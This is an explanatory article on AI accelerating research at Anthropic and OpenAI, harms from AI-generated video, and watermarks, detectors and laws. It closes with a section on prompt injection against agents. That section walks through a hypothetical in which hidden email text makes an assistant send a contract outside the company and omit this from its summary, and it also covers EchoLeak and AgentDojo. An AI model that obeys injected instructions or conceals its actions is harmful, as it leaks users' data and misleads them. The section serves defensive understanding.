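OpenAI's researchers still supplied most of the important ideas. They credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

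### Is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

Agents can speed up AI research without working alone. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much they were speeding it up at Anthropic, and it published its report on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR internal test results, data on training and computing power, and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a detailed account.

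METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's index of test results showed a 1.9-fold speedup since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three internal models that were better than any the public had seen.

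METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Its best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research, but it called this number very uncertain. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its old level, Anthropic would have advanced at about 1.2 times the old pace without using AI in research.

METR was told that researchers mainly used AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions were still less important. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, doing the other half 12 times faster makes the whole project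 only about 1.8 times faster.

The public can't check the most important part of the argument. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to trust its judgment more than they should. METR is independent, but the major AI companies give it free use of their models. Naam called the redactions irresponsible and contrasted them with OpenAI's more detailed figures.

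There are other explanations for the acceleration. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR noted that earlier growth may have been unusually slow, making the later pace look more impressive, and that the index covers only tasks that are easy to check. Given these doubts and the missing evidence, the cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself.

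The result matters for safety because Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before reaching that threshold, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its internal AI development more closely. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached it. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as suggesting that they had, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

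"RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system speeds up the development of the next. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study, and it said it had no confidence in this conclusion.

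## What harm has AI-generated video done?

The best-documented harms from AI-generated video are fraud and sexual images of people who never agreed to them. People have also used it to spread false news and to show real people, living and dead, saying things they never said. There is little evidence so far that it has changed an election result. Most counts of these harms combine video with cloned voices and still pictures, so it is often unclear how much of the damage depended on video.

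### Fraud

Early in 2024, scammers used a fake video call to trick a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of a multinational company into sending HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers. Everyone else on the call was an imitation of a real colleague, including the chief financial officer. Police said the scammers made the imitations from video and audio they had found on YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

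The company was Arup, a British engineering firm. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first and discovered the fraud only after checking with the company. Arup told CNN, in a statement KTVZ also carried, that the criminals had used fake voices and images. ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim* notes that Arup declined to confirm the size of the loss, so the widely reported figure comes from the police and the press.

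Realistic video probably mattered in this case, because a call full of familiar faces helps overcome someone's doubts. But criminals have long posed as executives or suppliers by email, often with only a convincing message. The FBI lists losses of $3 billion in 2025 from such "business email compromise".

The FBI's report on 2025 was its first to count AI-related fraud separately. According to PPC Land, it recorded 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion people reported losing to online crime that year. The average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. These scams tend to be expensive, which is one likely reason for the higher average.

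The FBI compiles these numbers from public complaints. The true total could be much higher, because many victims never complain and others don't realise that a voice or face was synthetic. Some complainants may also blame AI wrongly. The $893 million is a poor estimate of the harm from video in particular, because the category also includes fake social media profiles, cloned voices and forged identity documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), alongside bogus videos of celebrities or relatives. It also can't show a trend yet, since there is no earlier year to compare it with and the FBI published the 2025 figures only in April 2026.

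### Sexual images without consent

The most careful counts of AI-generated sexual abuse imagery come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts find and check child sexual abuse material online and work to have websites remove it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI videos of child sexual abuse | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Realistic AI still images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
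| Reports from British children who believed that sexual images of them were fake | – | 397 | 420 |

The video figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Of the 2025 AI videos, 65% were in the most serious category in UK law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. The 2025 figure for still images comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, and the 2026 figure comes from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

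The IWF can only count the videos its analysts find, so the more than 260-fold rise in a year doesn't show that offenders made 260 times as many. Because the count started at 13, finding one large collection would multiply it. The count of still images has also varied widely. The IWF reported that images and videos together rose by 14% in 2025, which implies that still images fell by about a third from about 7,000 in 2024. The number of still images then rose sharply in 2026. Offenders may have switched to video in 2025 as the tools improved, or the analysts may have come across different sites. Either way, AI video of child abuse went from very rare to common in the material the analysts saw.

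AI images made up only 1% of the abuse images that the IWF dealt with in 2025. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images, and the most common apparent age was 7 to 10. AI images can still harm real children. The charity found subscription sites where customers could generate pictures from models of particular children, and some of these models were clearly based on known victims of abuse.

Other victims are children whose ordinary photographs someone has altered. "Nudification" apps turn a picture of a clothed adult or child into a fake nude. Since 2025, British under-18s who ask the Report Remove helpline to take down a sexual image of themselves have been able to say that they think it is fake. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), "fake" includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Analysts confirmed that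 221 of these reports in 2025, and 268 in the first half of 2026, involved images that met the legal definition of abuse material. Some of the increase may come from more children learning about the helpline. The number of victims is probably much larger than the number of reports, because a child has to know that the image exists and be willing to report it.

Nudification doesn't require video, and a blackmailer can threaten a teenager with a single picture. A skilled person could fake a nude photo long before 2023, but AI made it possible for anyone to do so in moments with a picture from social media. The Internet Watch Foundation worries that extortion gangs will use such images, since they would no longer have to trick a child into sending a real nude photo.

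### Real people in Sora 2

When OpenAI launched the Sora 2 app in September 2025, its policy required living people to opt in before the app could reproduce their faces and voices. Users nevertheless made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in. Cranston went to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and on October 20 OpenAI, the union and several talent agencies published a joint statement (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). In it, OpenAI expressed regret for "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

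Dead people can't opt in to appearing in Sora 2 videos, and users made many videos of them. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) mentions Robin Williams and Martin Luther King Jr. Some videos showed King using racist language, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. King's daughter Bernice objected, and OpenAI blocked further videos of him in mid-October, about two weeks after Sora 2 launched. Gutierrez (2025) reports that OpenAI also saw free-speech interests in depicting historical figures. That concern is reasonable, since banning all such videos would also stop a history teacher from animating a speech. But if OpenAI blocks videos only when a family complains, people without a famous estate have little protection.

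AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) likewise describes OpenAI as acting on videos of public figures only after an outcry. Impressionists and video editors could already make a famous person appear to say things they never said, but this took skill and time, and viewers could usually tell. With Sora 2, people did it for fun by typing a sentence.

### False news on request

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested how readily Sora 2 would produce fake news footage (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). It took 20 false claims that had spread in the previous three weeks, leaving out those about named officials because Sora was supposed to refuse them. It typed each claim into the app as a statement. If Sora refused, it tried up to two rewordings, for example by replacing "ICE agent" with "immigration official".

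Sora made videos for 11 of the 20 claims at the first attempt, and the rewordings brought the total to 16. Most looked like news broadcasts, with a presenter reading out the falsehood. Others showed the supposed event, such as a Moldovan election official destroying ballots. Sora made videos for all five of the claims that came from Russian influence operations.

With only 20 claims, the true success rate for claims of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. The test also measured what a determined person could get, not how often users tried. Every claim had already spread without Sora, so people had believed it without video. Video could still make such claims more persuasive. One false story about immigration officers detaining a toddler originally came with a blurry, cropped picture, and Sora's version looked much more real.

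Sora's refusals were inconsistent. It declined to show the National Guard pepper-spraying left-wing protesters, but Rubinson and Chomnalez found three viral Sora videos that people cited as proof of police doing much the same to anti-fascist protesters. The videos got millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok, and many viewers apparently believed them even though all three still carried the Sora watermark. When asked for "Ukraine's wartime chief", the app produced a man who looked like President Zelensky, though the same prompt failed a few days later. Other researchers got videos of bomb scares and mass shootings, according to RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025).

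OpenAI told NewsGuard that it acted against misuse it detected, marked its videos, and could trace them with internal search tools. It did not answer a question about how easily people could remove the watermark. The company has since closed Sora for business reasons, but other companies sell models of similar or better quality.

### Did deepfakes change elections?

Expectations for 2024 were grim. The World Economic Forum ranked false information as the world's most severe short-term risk, and the European Commission's Věra Jourová compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb. Nearly half the world's population could vote in elections in 2023 and 2024.

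The best-known incident that followed involved only audio. In January 2024, up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. The magician who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. In the campaign's last weeks, people used ordinary posts and speeches to spread the most prominent falsehoods, which were about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven these claims.

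The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results in 2024, Tech Policy Press reports. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's worldwide database of political AI content, identifying its purpose and estimating the cost of making something similar without AI. Half of the cases weren't deceptive, and the deceptive ones could have been produced cheaply by other means. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the demand for false information matters more than the supply, because people readily accept weak evidence for things they want to believe.

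This is a strong argument against blaming AI for political falsehoods in general, but a weaker measure of how much damage deepfakes did. The database contains only cases that someone noticed, so it would miss a fake that circulated unnoticed in private chats, and it counts a video seen by ten million people the same as one seen by a hundred. The costs are also from 2024, when most video models still made short, silent clips. People then faked a politician's speech mostly by cloning a voice or altering the lips in real footage. A convincing scene of an event that never happened would have required actors and a set, but now costs about a dollar to make.

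Evidence from later elections mostly describes how people used AI rather than its effects. Russian media spread stories of torn ballots and repeat voting during Moldova's election in September 2025, but NewsGuard made the Sora videos of these stories itself, as tests. In the United States, The American Prospect (2026) described politics as flooded with deepfakes by April 2026, and The Nation (2026) reported AI-generated attack ads in New York, Virginia and Texas. Campaigns themselves were using synthetic video, so it is harder to treat deepfakes as the work of foreign agents or pranksters.

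The effect of deepfakes on votes is hard to measure because nobody can rerun an election without them. People who see a fake about a candidate often follow accounts that already oppose that candidate, so they would vote differently from other people even without the fake. Researchers can show a fake to a random group, but they have to tell the participants the truth afterwards, and deceiving thousands of voters just before they vote would be unethical.

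The effects could also be too small to detect and still matter. Suppose a million people vote, a fake video reaches 5% of them, and 1% of those viewers switch to the other leading candidate. Those 500 people change the gap between the candidates by 1,000 votes, or 0.1 percentage points. That change could decide a very close race, but an opinion poll with a margin of error of 3 points would miss it. A finding of "no significant evidence" therefore rules out a large effect much better than a small one.

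Deepfakes may also influence opinions without changing votes. The political scientist Schiff, whom PolitiFact interviewed, thought they had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties and reinforcing misleading views of candidates. Even an obvious fake can do this, because supporters may enjoy and share one that insults the other side.

### How well do people spot AI video?

In four studies with recent models, people were somewhat better than chance at telling AI-generated video from real video. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used five-second clips of one person speaking, made with seven models, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) showed 87 people 36 clips of films, historical scenes and nature. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had 973 American adults judge 18 everyday scenes each.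 Runway tested its own Gen-4.5 on 1,043 people.

| Study | AI videos identified | Real videos identified | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | 52.6% | 76.0% | 64%, if half the videos are AI |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% | 64% | 60% |
| Xue and colleagues | – | – | 62.5% |
| Runway | – | – | 57.1% |

In *DF26*, people labelled 52.6% of the fake videos and 24% of the real ones as "AI". If they had only been guessing, the two rates would have been equal, so they could partly tell the difference, and the paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", goes too far. More worryingly, these fakes were harder to spot than older kinds. People spotted 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other recent collections, which consist largely of swapped faces and altered lips. A model that generates the whole scene leaves no join between a false face and a real body.

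How a video is generated may also affect whether people can spot it. In Sarfraz and colleagues' test, people identified as AI-generated 79% of the clips in which a model had animated a still picture, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from text. Each method used a different model, so the gap may be due more to the models than to the methods.

Runway reported that only 99 of 1,043 people (9.5%) got at least 15 of 20 videos right, its threshold for reliable detection. Most of them may have been lucky rather than unusually skilled. If everyone had the same 57.1% chance of being right on each video, about 80 people would reach that threshold by luck.

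AI-generated video is probably harder to spot in real life than in these tests. The participants knew to look for it, while someone scrolling through a feed usually isn't looking. But the three academic studies removed the sound, which might have helped participants identify some fakes, and Sarfraz's and Xue's teams deliberately chose realistic clips. Runway generated each video only once and didn't select the best results, yet its participants had the lowest score.

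Xue and colleagues also asked people to predict their scores. On average, people predicted 62% and got 62%, but they tended to think they were better than others, by about 13 places in a line of 100. Those who were too sure of their individual judgments were more willing to share the videos and more likely to call them real. This is only a correlation, so making people less certain might not change what they share.

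### Doubt about real footage

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on camera can claim that a genuine recording is fake. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit.

Experiments support part of this idea. In *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), 100 people watched either AI-generated or real videos, and then everyone watched real ones. Seeing the AI videos first disrupted people's confidence in the real ones. The study was small and did not test whether a politician's denial works. Sarfraz and colleagues describe a general bias towards suspecting AI, and people in their test did mistake real nature footage for AI slightly more than half the time. But across all the clips, half of which were AI, people answered "AI" a little less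 than half the time on average, which doesn't support a general bias.

Doubt about whether nature footage is real rarely matters much, but the same doubt can affect evidence of war crimes or police violence. Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI, said Sora had made people uncertain about everything from casual comedy to conflict footage from Iran. He said the consequences "will reverberate even if the app is gone" (Field, 2026, *Why OpenAI killed Sora*).

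Nobody knows how many people have benefited from lying that real footage is fake, because when the lie succeeds, people believe it. The lie can work even if no one has made a deepfake of the event, as long as viewers think someone could have. Catching more fakes would therefore not fully solve the problem, and people with genuine footage also need a way to prove where it came from.

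## Can labels, detectors and laws limit deceptive video?

Labels, detectors and laws can limit some deceptive video, mainly when the people who make or host it cooperate. A large AI company can mark everything its models produce, and a photographer can sign genuine footage, but someone who runs an open model at home to deceive people will do neither. Detectors don't need anyone's cooperation, but they make too many mistakes on real-world material to establish on their own whether a video is real. The strictest laws cover sexual images, and much of their enforcement began only in 2026.

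### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal hidden in generated content so that software can later recognise the content. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had added its watermark, SynthID, to more than ten billion images and video frames.

SynthID uses two networks. The encoder makes tiny changes to a finished picture, and the decoder checks a picture for those changes. Training looks for the pair that solves this problem:

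$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(g(\tau(f(x))),+1\big)+\ell\big(g(\tau(x)),-1\big)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\varepsilon$$

- $x$ is a picture, $f$ is the encoder and $g$ is the decoder.
- $\tau$ is a random everyday change, such as cropping or compression.
- $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, where $+1$ means "marked" and $-1$ means "unmarked".
- $d$ measures how different two pictures look, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference allowed.

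The decoder should tell marked pictures from unmarked ones even after ordinary editing, while the mark stays invisible. These aims conflict, because a stronger mark survives more editing but is easier to see. Adding a hidden message, such as a code for the model that made the picture, makes both aims harder to meet. To test invisibility, Google's engineers look at a marked and an unmarked copy side by side and try to pick the marked one. If the mark is invisible, they should be right only about half the time, as they would be by guessing.

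The decoder produces a score, so checking for the watermark is a statistical test. Engineers run the decoder on many unmarked pictures and choose a threshold score that very few of them exceed. Gowal and colleagues compare watermarking systems at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Even at that rate, a platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag a million of them.

If the decoder finds the mark, that is usually strong evidence that the picture came from a Google model. If it doesn't, the picture may have come from another company's model, or editing may have removed the mark. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and try to make attacks difficult and expensive. An attacker may want to remove the mark from a fake, or add it to genuine footage so that people dismiss it as AI-generated.

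Open-weight models are a bigger gap. SynthID is added after generation, so Google can use one watermark for all its models and easily switch it on or off. But people who download a model control the software that runs it and can skip such a step. A developer can build the mark into the model itself, but users can still retrain the model. Open video models were close to the best by 2026, so people who want unmarked video give up little quality.

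### Provenance data

Provenance data is signed information attached to a file that records how someone made and edited it. Unlike a watermark on AI video, it can also help people prove that real footage is genuine. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and companies often call the data "Content Credentials". It works in four steps:

1. A camera, editing program or AI service writes a record of how it made the file.
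2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key.
4. If someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the earlier one.

The resulting chain can show, for example, that a news photographer's camera recorded a clip and that an editor later shortened it. If someone changes the clip in other software, the hash no longer matches. The signature doesn't prove that the scene was real, because a camera can film a staged event or a screen.

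The coalition's members include Sony, Nikon, the Associated Press, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to a Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. But the system is voluntary, and it is of little use if platforms ignore the data.

Files also lose the record easily. The Decoder found that Sora's download button kept it, but another ordinary way of saving the video did not. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, lost the record by saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that a video is either genuine or AI-generated, especially since many genuine videos never had one.

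### Detectors

Detectors search the video itself for traces of AI. They often do very well on academic test sets, but *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on material that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The collection came from 88 websites and included 45 hours of video.

The table shows each open-source video detector's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a random fake video higher than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

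| Detector | Original test sets | Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 |

Chandra and colleagues report an average drop of 50% for video, but the figures in this table average about 41%. Either way, two of the three detectors were no better than guessing.

One reason is that the detectors had been trained on older kinds of fakes. GenConViT and FTCN were much less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models. Retraining on some of the new material closed most of that gap and raised GenConViT's accuracy to 75%. The best commercial detector reached 78%, and none reached the 90% that Chandra and colleagues expect human analysts to exceed. But the analysts had an advantage because they could search the web for a clip's original source.

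The test is probably harder than everyday use, since people often submitted clips they couldn't judge themselves. But it left out videos without realistic faces, so it can't show how well detectors would handle a fake explosion, for example. All its videos also predate Veo 3 and Sora 2.

More recently, NewsGuard tested whether chatbots could recognise Sora videos. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT missed 92% of the fakes, although OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and Sora. Grok said one fake was authentic because it came from "Sora News", a programme that doesn't exist. These results are a reason not to rely on chatbots to detect fakes, but they don't measure how well the best specialised detectors work.

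Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose it catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real clips, and 1 clip in 100 is fake. The probability that a flagged clip is fake is:

$$P(\text{fake}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.95\times0.01}{0.95\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}\approx0.16$$

If 100 of 10,000 clips were fake, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both fake and real clips would flag 95 of the fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real clips. About 16% of the clips it flagged would be fake. If the best commercial detector were right 78% of the time on both kinds of clip, that share would be below 4%.

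How often an alarm is right depends as much on the share of videos that are fake as on the detector. If a journalist checks only suspicious clips, and half of them are fake, 95% of the first detector's alarms would be right. A platform that used the same detector to delete videos automatically would mostly delete real ones, because few of its videos are fake. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise the share of correct alarms on the platform to about 91%.

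### Do platforms show the labels?

Most viewers will learn that a video is AI-generated only if the platform tells them, even when the file has a watermark or signed data. The Washington Post generated a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, and the notice was hard to find, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*.

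A single clip can't show how often a platform fails, but larger tests also found many missing labels. Indicator published 516 posts over three weeks and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content, despite their promises to do so. For a later audit, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI:

| Platform | Share labelled |
|---|---|
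| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

The result depended on the tool that made the content, the device used to upload it and the platform. The conditions were favourable, because the tools came from large companies that support labelling and nobody was trying to hide anything. Content from people who want to deceive is probably labelled less often.

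### What do the laws require?

| Law | Applies from | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal part | 19 May 2025 | People may not knowingly publish intimate images of others without consent, including AI forgeries |
| China's labelling rules | September 2025 | Platforms must review and label AI content |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform part | 19 May 2026 | Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request |
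| EU AI Act, transparency rules | 2 August 2026, with a later date for some marks | Deepfakes need labels, and AI content needs machine-readable marks |
| EU ban on nudification apps | 2 December 2026 | Nobody may sell or use AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent |

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images, not fake news or fraud. The National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) explains that an AI image counts as a "digital forgery" only if a reasonable viewer couldn't tell it from a real one. A cruder fake may fall outside that definition, though it can still humiliate someone.

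The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the platform rules. It opened a website for complaints and wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. When enforcement began, it sent warning letters to several platforms over possible violations. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

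Mondaq's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* points out that the Act doesn't clearly define a "valid" request, so it's unclear whether a platform must remove an image once the form is complete or only if the complaint is true. Because platforms have 48 hours to decide and could face a large fine, removing the image is often their safest choice. That helps victims, but platforms could also remove lawful images after false complaints.

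Prosecutors have already used the Act's criminal provisions. In April 2026 an Ohio man, James Strahler, pleaded guilty to crimes that included publishing digital forgeries, in what the Justice Department believed was the first conviction under the Act. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The sentence also covered cyberstalking and child sexual abuse material, so it is a poor guide to the penalty for publishing a single deepfake. In another case, the department seized the domain names of websites that had allegedly published AI-generated intimate images.

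**China.** China's rules require platforms to check content made with other companies' tools. This could cover unmarked videos that a rule for AI developers would miss, but the platforms then depend on detectors, which make the errors described above.

**European Union.** The EU's transparency rules apply to companies that provide AI systems and companies that use them. Enforcement began on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

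The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, gave some companies more time to add machine-readable marks. Faisal (2026) explains in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* that systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December. FLUX 3, released in July, would therefore have had four extra months. The Commission's voluntary code, published on 10 June, describes practical ways to comply. The marking rule has applied to older systems only since the start of December, so it is too early to judge its effect.

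### The first days of the EU's nudification ban

The EU ban covers the tools themselves rather than how their output is labelled. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* lists fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. On the day it began to apply, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of such apps. The Commission is collecting comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

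*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that most of the biggest sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries that day. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten leading sites were online and that the tenth, which was under Estonian law, seemed to have closed. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, about 6.3 million of them from the EU.

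The researchers also tested the sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. No site rejected it, and five produced a nude image for free, according to Krone's *KI-Deepfakes* (2026). Nine sites mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box to tick. Green members of the European Parliament, who want stricter enforcement, commissioned the research, but others can easily check whether a website is online.

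One day is too short to show that the ban has failed. A more lasting problem is that Austria and two other EU countries still had not set up an authority to enforce the AI Act, although the deadline was August 2025.

### Whom do labels help?

Labels are most useful to people who want others to know where a video came from. A reporter with footage of police violence can show a signed record from the camera, which makes it harder for officials to dismiss the footage as fake. A filmmaker can disclose the use of AI without explaining it under every copy. Investigators can also learn more from a watermark than from a detector, because the watermark's hidden message can identify the model that made a video. Gowal and colleagues stress that detecting AI content doesn't by itself establish its origin.

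But viewers may overlook a label, as many apparently did with the visible watermark on the viral Sora videos of police and protesters.

Determined abusers can avoid labels. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, so safeguards at any one company would probably not have stopped him. A label also does little to help the victim of a fake nude, who can suffer from the image even if everyone knows it is fake.

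Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeted and Ignored* that EU rules before the ban acted too late, relied on victims to find and report the images, and put the strictest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the harm was on small, often offshore sites. They searched 200 websites for members of the European Parliament and linked one in six of the women to deepfake pornography. That figure includes search results and pages that only advertise nudification tools. They found manipulated images still online for eight members, all of them women, who make up about 3% of the parliament's female members.

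Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models too, and want duties for app stores, payment companies and web hosts. Such duties could work against the large nudification sites, which depend on ordinary businesses. All ten sites in the December test used the internet company Cloudflare, eight let people log in with a Google account, and at least five took payment through services such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. The sites would be harder to run and to pay for without these services, but someone with an open model on their own computer doesn't need them.

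## Why can agents be hijacked by the text they read?

An attacker can hijack an agent because an LLM receives its user's instructions and outside text as one stream of tokens, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in content the LLM will read, so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. The best models of late 2026 resist most of these attacks, but attackers who can adapt and keep trying still get through.

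### One stream of tokens

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem in databases for almost 30 years. Suppose a website inserts whatever a visitor types into a command written in SQL, the language of many databases. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name may be able to read or change the whole database. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text only as data.

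*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that LLMs don't separate instructions from data. An LLM only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. If a recruiter asks an LLM to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a sentence asking for approval, both the request and the hidden sentence influence the prediction.

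Developers can put labels around outside text and train the model to give that text less weight. But the labels are tokens too, and training only makes the right response more likely. Attackers can also imitate text the model gives more weight. In a large public competition, the most successful of 27 strategies was to write text that looked like the model's own reasoning.

David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix such a program by making it check who is asking. An LLM can't reliably make that check when the user's request and the attacker's text arrive in the same stream.

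The consequences of an injection are worse for an agent than for a chatbot. If a chatbot only summarises web pages, an injection can spoil the summary, but an agent may be able to send emails, run commands or make payments. An agent also reads more outside text, because every web page and file it opens goes into its context. Injected instructions can also end up in any notes it saves for later.

### How an email assistant could leak a document

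Suppose a company gives its employees an assistant that can read their email, search the company's files and send messages.

1. An attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. It also contains a passage in invisible text that asks the assistant to find a certain contract and send it to an outside address.
2. The employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's email.
3. The scaffold adds the full text of each email, including the invisible passage, to the LLM's context.
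4. The LLM follows the passage and writes two tool calls, one to find the contract and one to send it. The scaffold carries them out because the assistant has permission to do both.
5. The assistant gives the employee a normal summary that doesn't mention the contract.

The employee did nothing wrong, and the attacker never had access to the company's systems. The attack needed private data, outside content and a way to send information out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". If any one of these were missing, this leak would fail, although an injection could still do other damage, such as deleting files.

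### From demonstrations to real products

Greshake and colleagues described this indirect form of the attack in 2023, when Microsoft had just connected its Bing chatbot to the web, and showed that text on a web page could take over a chatbot that read it. *AgentDojo*, a 2024 benchmark, tests agents against such attacks. It has 97 tasks, such as managing email or using an online bank, and 629 security tests that combine tasks with injections. Models at the time completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks on the best agents succeeded less than 25% of the time, and adding a separate attack detector lowered the rate to 8%.

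EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, closely resembled the email example. *Beware the poisoned prompt* (Collard, 2026) describes how hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant send out sensitive documents without the user clicking anything. Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it before any customer was known to have lost data, so Collard, an executive at a security training company, overstates the case by calling it a "devastating reality".

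Similar flaws keep appearing. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Anthropic's browser agent Claude for Chrome and agents' stored memories.

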